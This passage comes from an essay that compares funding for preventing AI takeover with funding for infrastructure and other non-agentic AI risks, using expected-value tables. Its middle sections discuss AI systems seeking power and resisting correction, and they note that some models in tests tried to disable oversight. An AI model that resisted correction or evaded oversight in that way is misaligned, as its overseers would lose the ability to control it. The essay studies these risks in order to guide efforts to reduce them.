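| Deaths in an infrastructure catastrophe | 1 million | 800 million | 2 million |
| Share of infrastructure catastrophes that end in extinction | None | 10% | About 1 in 8,000 |
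| Share of takeover risk that $100 million removes | 0.1% | No effect | 0.05% |

Different probability estimates could easily change which risk should get more spending, but they would have to differ greatly to change which has the larger expected loss. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of eight on the probability of extinction by 2100. A disagreement that large could change which programme prevents more deaths, but it is far too small to close an 800-fold gap in expected losses.

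The death toll is just as uncertain. If one million is the minimum for an infrastructure catastrophe rather than the expected toll, the average could be much higher. With the heavy-tailed distribution that fits blackouts (an exponent of 1.3), the average would be about four million, and infrastructure work would prevent twice as many deaths as takeover work. With the exponent for wars (0.7), the average would be about 32 million. But nearly four-fifths of that average comes from events that kill more than 100 million people, and an outage could hardly kill that many without setting off a war or something equally destructive.

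A takeover might also kill fewer than eight billion people. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) includes outcomes in which people survive but lose control of their future. If half of all takeovers killed nobody, the two programmes would prevent equal numbers of deaths. But a count of deaths leaves out permanent disempowerment, whether by a machine or a dictator, so the funder has to value that separately.

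Judgments about extinction risk also depend on values. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who can accept some risk of extinction in return for faster economic growth. A planner with little aversion to risk accepts a far higher chance of extinction than a cautious one, whose limit in one case is about 0.0028%.

If the funder also counts future generations, whether humanity can recover matters more than how many people die. With 100 billion future people, the expected loss from takeover would be about 10,800 times that from a recoverable infrastructure catastrophe. But if one infrastructure catastrophe in 4,000 led to extinction, the two programmes would prevent roughly equal losses however many future people there were. Nobody has evidence precise enough to tell whether that chance is one in 1,000 or one in 10,000.

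The ranking is most likely to reverse if the assumptions about tractability change. Infrastructure work can compete only because its proportional effect in the example is 400 times that of takeover work. Engineers can check part of that effect by counting how many faulty updates a new procedure stops. Nobody has measured how much spending reduces takeover risk, and halving Kosonen's assumed effect would produce a tie.

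### Sooner, and with fewer assumptions

People who would put non-agentic risks first often argue that these will arrive sooner. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs a version of this argument from media commentary. Its proponents argue that careless or malicious people could cause a disaster with AI long before anyone builds a superintelligent machine, and that work on these human failings would reduce the later risks too. Swoboda and colleagues agree that such work would prevent many serious harms, but they doubt that it would remove most of the need for work on takeover, partly because humanity may get only one chance to respond to a superintelligent system.

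The funder's figures already reflect timing, because each probability covers the same ten years. Giving infrastructure extra weight because its risk comes sooner would count timing twice. Timing still matters if some of the work can wait. If a takeover were impossible before the eighth year, the funder could spend on infrastructure now and study takeover later, with more relevant systems to test. That plan would fail if the research itself took ten years.

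Another argument is that the case for non-agentic risk requires fewer assumptions. *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* makes a case for concern that doesn't mention goals, agency or sudden leaps in AI ability:

1. Courts, governments and companies all need people in order to function, but AI may make it possible to build powerful systems that don't.
2. Engineers can improve every part of such systems, as they have improved aeroplanes, whereas they can't do the same with human minds.
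3. Human power will therefore grow within years or decades, and past growth in human power has increased existential risk.

This is a good reason to investigate AI, but it provides no probability, and the historical trend depends heavily on a few inventions such as nuclear weapons. The conclusion also covers every way rapid growth in power could end badly, including takeover, so it can't show that most of the risk is non-agentic.

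The extra assumptions behind takeover make it less likely, but a careful estimate of its probability already includes them. Lowering that estimate again because the scenario has many steps would be a mistake.

### Resistance to correction

A system with goals of its own, unlike a faulty grid model, might seek power and resist correction, as Carlsmith argues. This is the strongest reason to treat takeover differently, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung defend it against two objections.

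Some philosophers argue that a moderate amount of power would serve most goals about as well as an enormous amount, without requiring a fight with humanity. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that this depends on the goal, since "maximise pleasure" has no natural limit, unlike "have fun tonight". A vastly superior system might also find it easy to take power. Others argue that AI systems may act on a collection of habits learned in training rather than maximise anything. But such a system could learn to plan, and training could reinforce power-seeking habits if they were useful.

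AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) points out that language models, which learn largely by imitating people, are a poor fit for the classic picture of a single-minded maximiser. But developers now also train them to find correct answers by whatever reasoning works, which could make their behaviour less human. Even humanlike systems might compete with people for scarce resources, as people do with one another. In tests, some models have tried to disable oversight, but researchers can't be sure how accurately a model's written reasoning reflects what led it to act.

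Many critics reply that people would have several chances to intervene, such as declining to build a superintelligent system, keeping it away from weapons, or switching it off. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that interventions would work once such a system existed, because it could manipulate people and acquire resources without their help. If they are right, people would need to intervene earlier, while they are still in control.

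Resistance is a reason to expect a takeover to be permanent. It would also prevent people from learning by trial and error, which is how stock exchanges learned to use trading halts. But resistance doesn't make a takeover likely, and the estimate of eight billion deaths already assumes that nobody reverses it. A dictator whose power depended on obedient AI would also fight to keep that power, so resistance isn't unique to machines.

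### Do tools turn into agents?

One proposal for avoiding takeover is to build only tools, which provide answers and leave every action to people. Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that this arrangement wouldn't last. If human checks take up half the time a trading system needs to make a decision, improving the software can at most double the system's speed. A competitor that removes the checks can go much faster.

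Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose its own data, run experiments and decide how long to think can learn more efficiently than one that can't. An agent can also behave like a tool whenever action wouldn't help, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. He accepts that regulation or the fear of correlated failures could slow the shift from tools to agents. *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool asked for the best plan might recommend putting itself in charge, since it may be the most effective resource its user has.

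The way people use AI in 2026 supports the economic argument, especially in business. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared use of ChatGPT with use of Codex, OpenAI's tool for delegating longer tasks. By June, Codex produced 63.3% of the text and code that the two products generated for organisations, but only 16.5% of what they generated for individuals. A minority of heavy users accounted for Codex's share, as only 17.3% of organisational users and fewer than 1% of individual users had used it in the previous 28 days.

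In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) studied 177,436 publicly available tools that agents can use. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change something, for example by editing a file or sending money, rose from 27% to 65% of use, measured by downloads. About 90% of downloads involved software development, so the figures are weak evidence about the use of agents in power stations or hospitals.

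People also give agents more freedom to do the same work. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that producing a blog post took a median of 13 rounds of exchange in the company's chat products, but only one instruction in Claude Code, its tool for programmers.

These are mostly agents in the commercial sense, systems that plan and act for somebody else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users often set the agents' goals, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that no fully autonomous agents are yet in operation. Gwern was therefore largely right about the move from giving answers to taking actions, but that move doesn't show that the systems are acquiring objectives of their own.

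The trend probably increases both risks. As Stein points out, agents that can move money or change settings can turn a flaw in a shared model into damage. Companies are also deploying more of the planning systems that could seek power if their goals went wrong. The usage figures don't show which risk is growing faster.

### Does one worry displace another?

Critics often say that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. *Big Bang, Low Bar* responds to a *Nature* editorial that made this argument in 2023 and urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

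*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the idea in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines and short introductions about existential risk. Others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated various effects of AI. Reading about existential risk made people more likely to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, but it didn't consistently reduce their concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

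In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The effect did not appear in the larger third experiment.

The study does not prove that the distraction claim is false, though *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats it as proof. The study's experiments measured people's opinions after they had read a few headlines, not the effect of years of news coverage on laws or budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the effects on funding and regulation as open questions.

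Swoboda and colleagues note that American politicians continued to act on deepfakes, fraud and bias as concern about extinction grew, and that organisations working on present harms continued to receive funding. But *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) warns that if people define AI safety as the prevention of future catastrophes, research on present harms automatically loses priority, and experts on those harms lose their place in policy discussions.

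The public can worry about biased software and extinction at the same time, but when a funder with a fixed budget spends a dollar on one, it has a dollar less for the other, unless the same project helps with both.

### Credit shared benefits once

Some projects reduce both kinds of risk. An AI system trying to seize power would find it easier if it already ran the electrical grid and nobody remembered how to operate the grid without it. Manual controls and independent backups would reduce that advantage, though they might not stop a superintelligent system. They are more likely to help against a less capable one.

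Suppose $20 million spent on staged updates and manual controls removes 30% of the infrastructure risk and so prevents 3,000 expected deaths. If the project also cut takeover risk by just 0.0375%, that side effect would prevent another 3,000, because takeover's expected loss is so large. But nobody can measure an effect that small, so it would be easy to justify almost any resilience project by claiming one. A funder should ask specifically how the project would reduce takeover risk, and check whether it is worthwhile without that benefit.

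If the advisers settle on a 0.01% cut in takeover risk, the side effect counts as 800 deaths averted. The funder should record the project once, with a cost of $20 million and a benefit of 3,800 deaths averted. If the infrastructure team reported 3,800 and the takeover team also claimed the 800, the total would count those 800 twice. Estimates also need correcting when projects reduce the same risk, since two independent measures that would each remove 30% of it remove 51% together, not 60%.

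Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current techniques for making AI follow its users' intentions plausibly also make it easier to misuse. If such a technique prevented 8,000 expected deaths from takeover but added 2,000 from misuse, it would prevent 6,000 on balance. To reduce both dangers, they see more promise in good governance, more robust systems, and control methods that limit what an AI system can do even if its goals are bad.

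### When to split the budget

If every dollar spent on preventing takeover saved more lives than a dollar spent on infrastructure, the funder should spend everything on preventing takeover. Splitting the budget makes sense when the first dollars in one area achieve much more than later ones. Suppose the first $20 million of infrastructure work removes 30% of the risk, but the next $80 million removes only another 10%. For simplicity, the figures below leave out side effects and assume that takeover work has constant returns.

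| Allocation | Infrastructure deaths prevented | Takeover deaths prevented | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million to infrastructure | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 |
| $100 million to takeover | 0 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| $20 million to infrastructure, $80 million to takeover | 3,000 | 6,400 | 9,400 |

The first $20 million of infrastructure work prevents 150 deaths per million dollars, and the rest prevents 12.5. Takeover work prevents 80. The split therefore remains the best of the three choices even if takeover work is half as effective as the funder thinks, or nearly twice as effective. Nobody knows exactly how tractable takeover is, but the funder doesn't need an exact estimate to choose the split.

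A small donor usually has no reason to split donations between the two areas. A $10,000 donation can't exhaust the best opportunities in either, so all of it should go to the area where the next dollar does more good. That may be work on AI takeover if other funders have already paid for the cheap infrastructure work.

### When to pay for information first

The accumulative collapse has the same expected loss as takeover, so the funder might consider spending the remaining $80 million on preventing the collapse instead. Suppose its advisers think $100 million is equally likely to remove 0.15% of the risk or none of it. Then $80 million would prevent 4,800 deaths on average, compared with 6,400 for preventing takeover, so the money looks better spent on takeover.

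Suppose a study could reveal in advance whether the work on accumulative risk would succeed. If it would, the funder could spend $80 million on that work and prevent 9,600 deaths. If not, the funder could still spend the money on takeover risk and prevent 6,400. The average is 8,000, which is 1,600 more than without the study. Since the study would be paid for out of the same $80 million, it would be worth funding if it cost less than $16 million. Any real study would be less reliable and therefore worth less.

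Information is useful for this decision only if it could change what the funder does. If the infrastructure catastrophe turned out to have a probability of 2% rather than 1%, the benefit of infrastructure work would double. But the funder would already be spending the first $20 million on that work, and spending the next $80 million on it would still prevent fewer deaths than spending it on takeover work. A study of how social harms respond to policy would be more useful. The funder could begin the first $20 million of infrastructure work while waiting for the study, since neither result would change that part of the plan.
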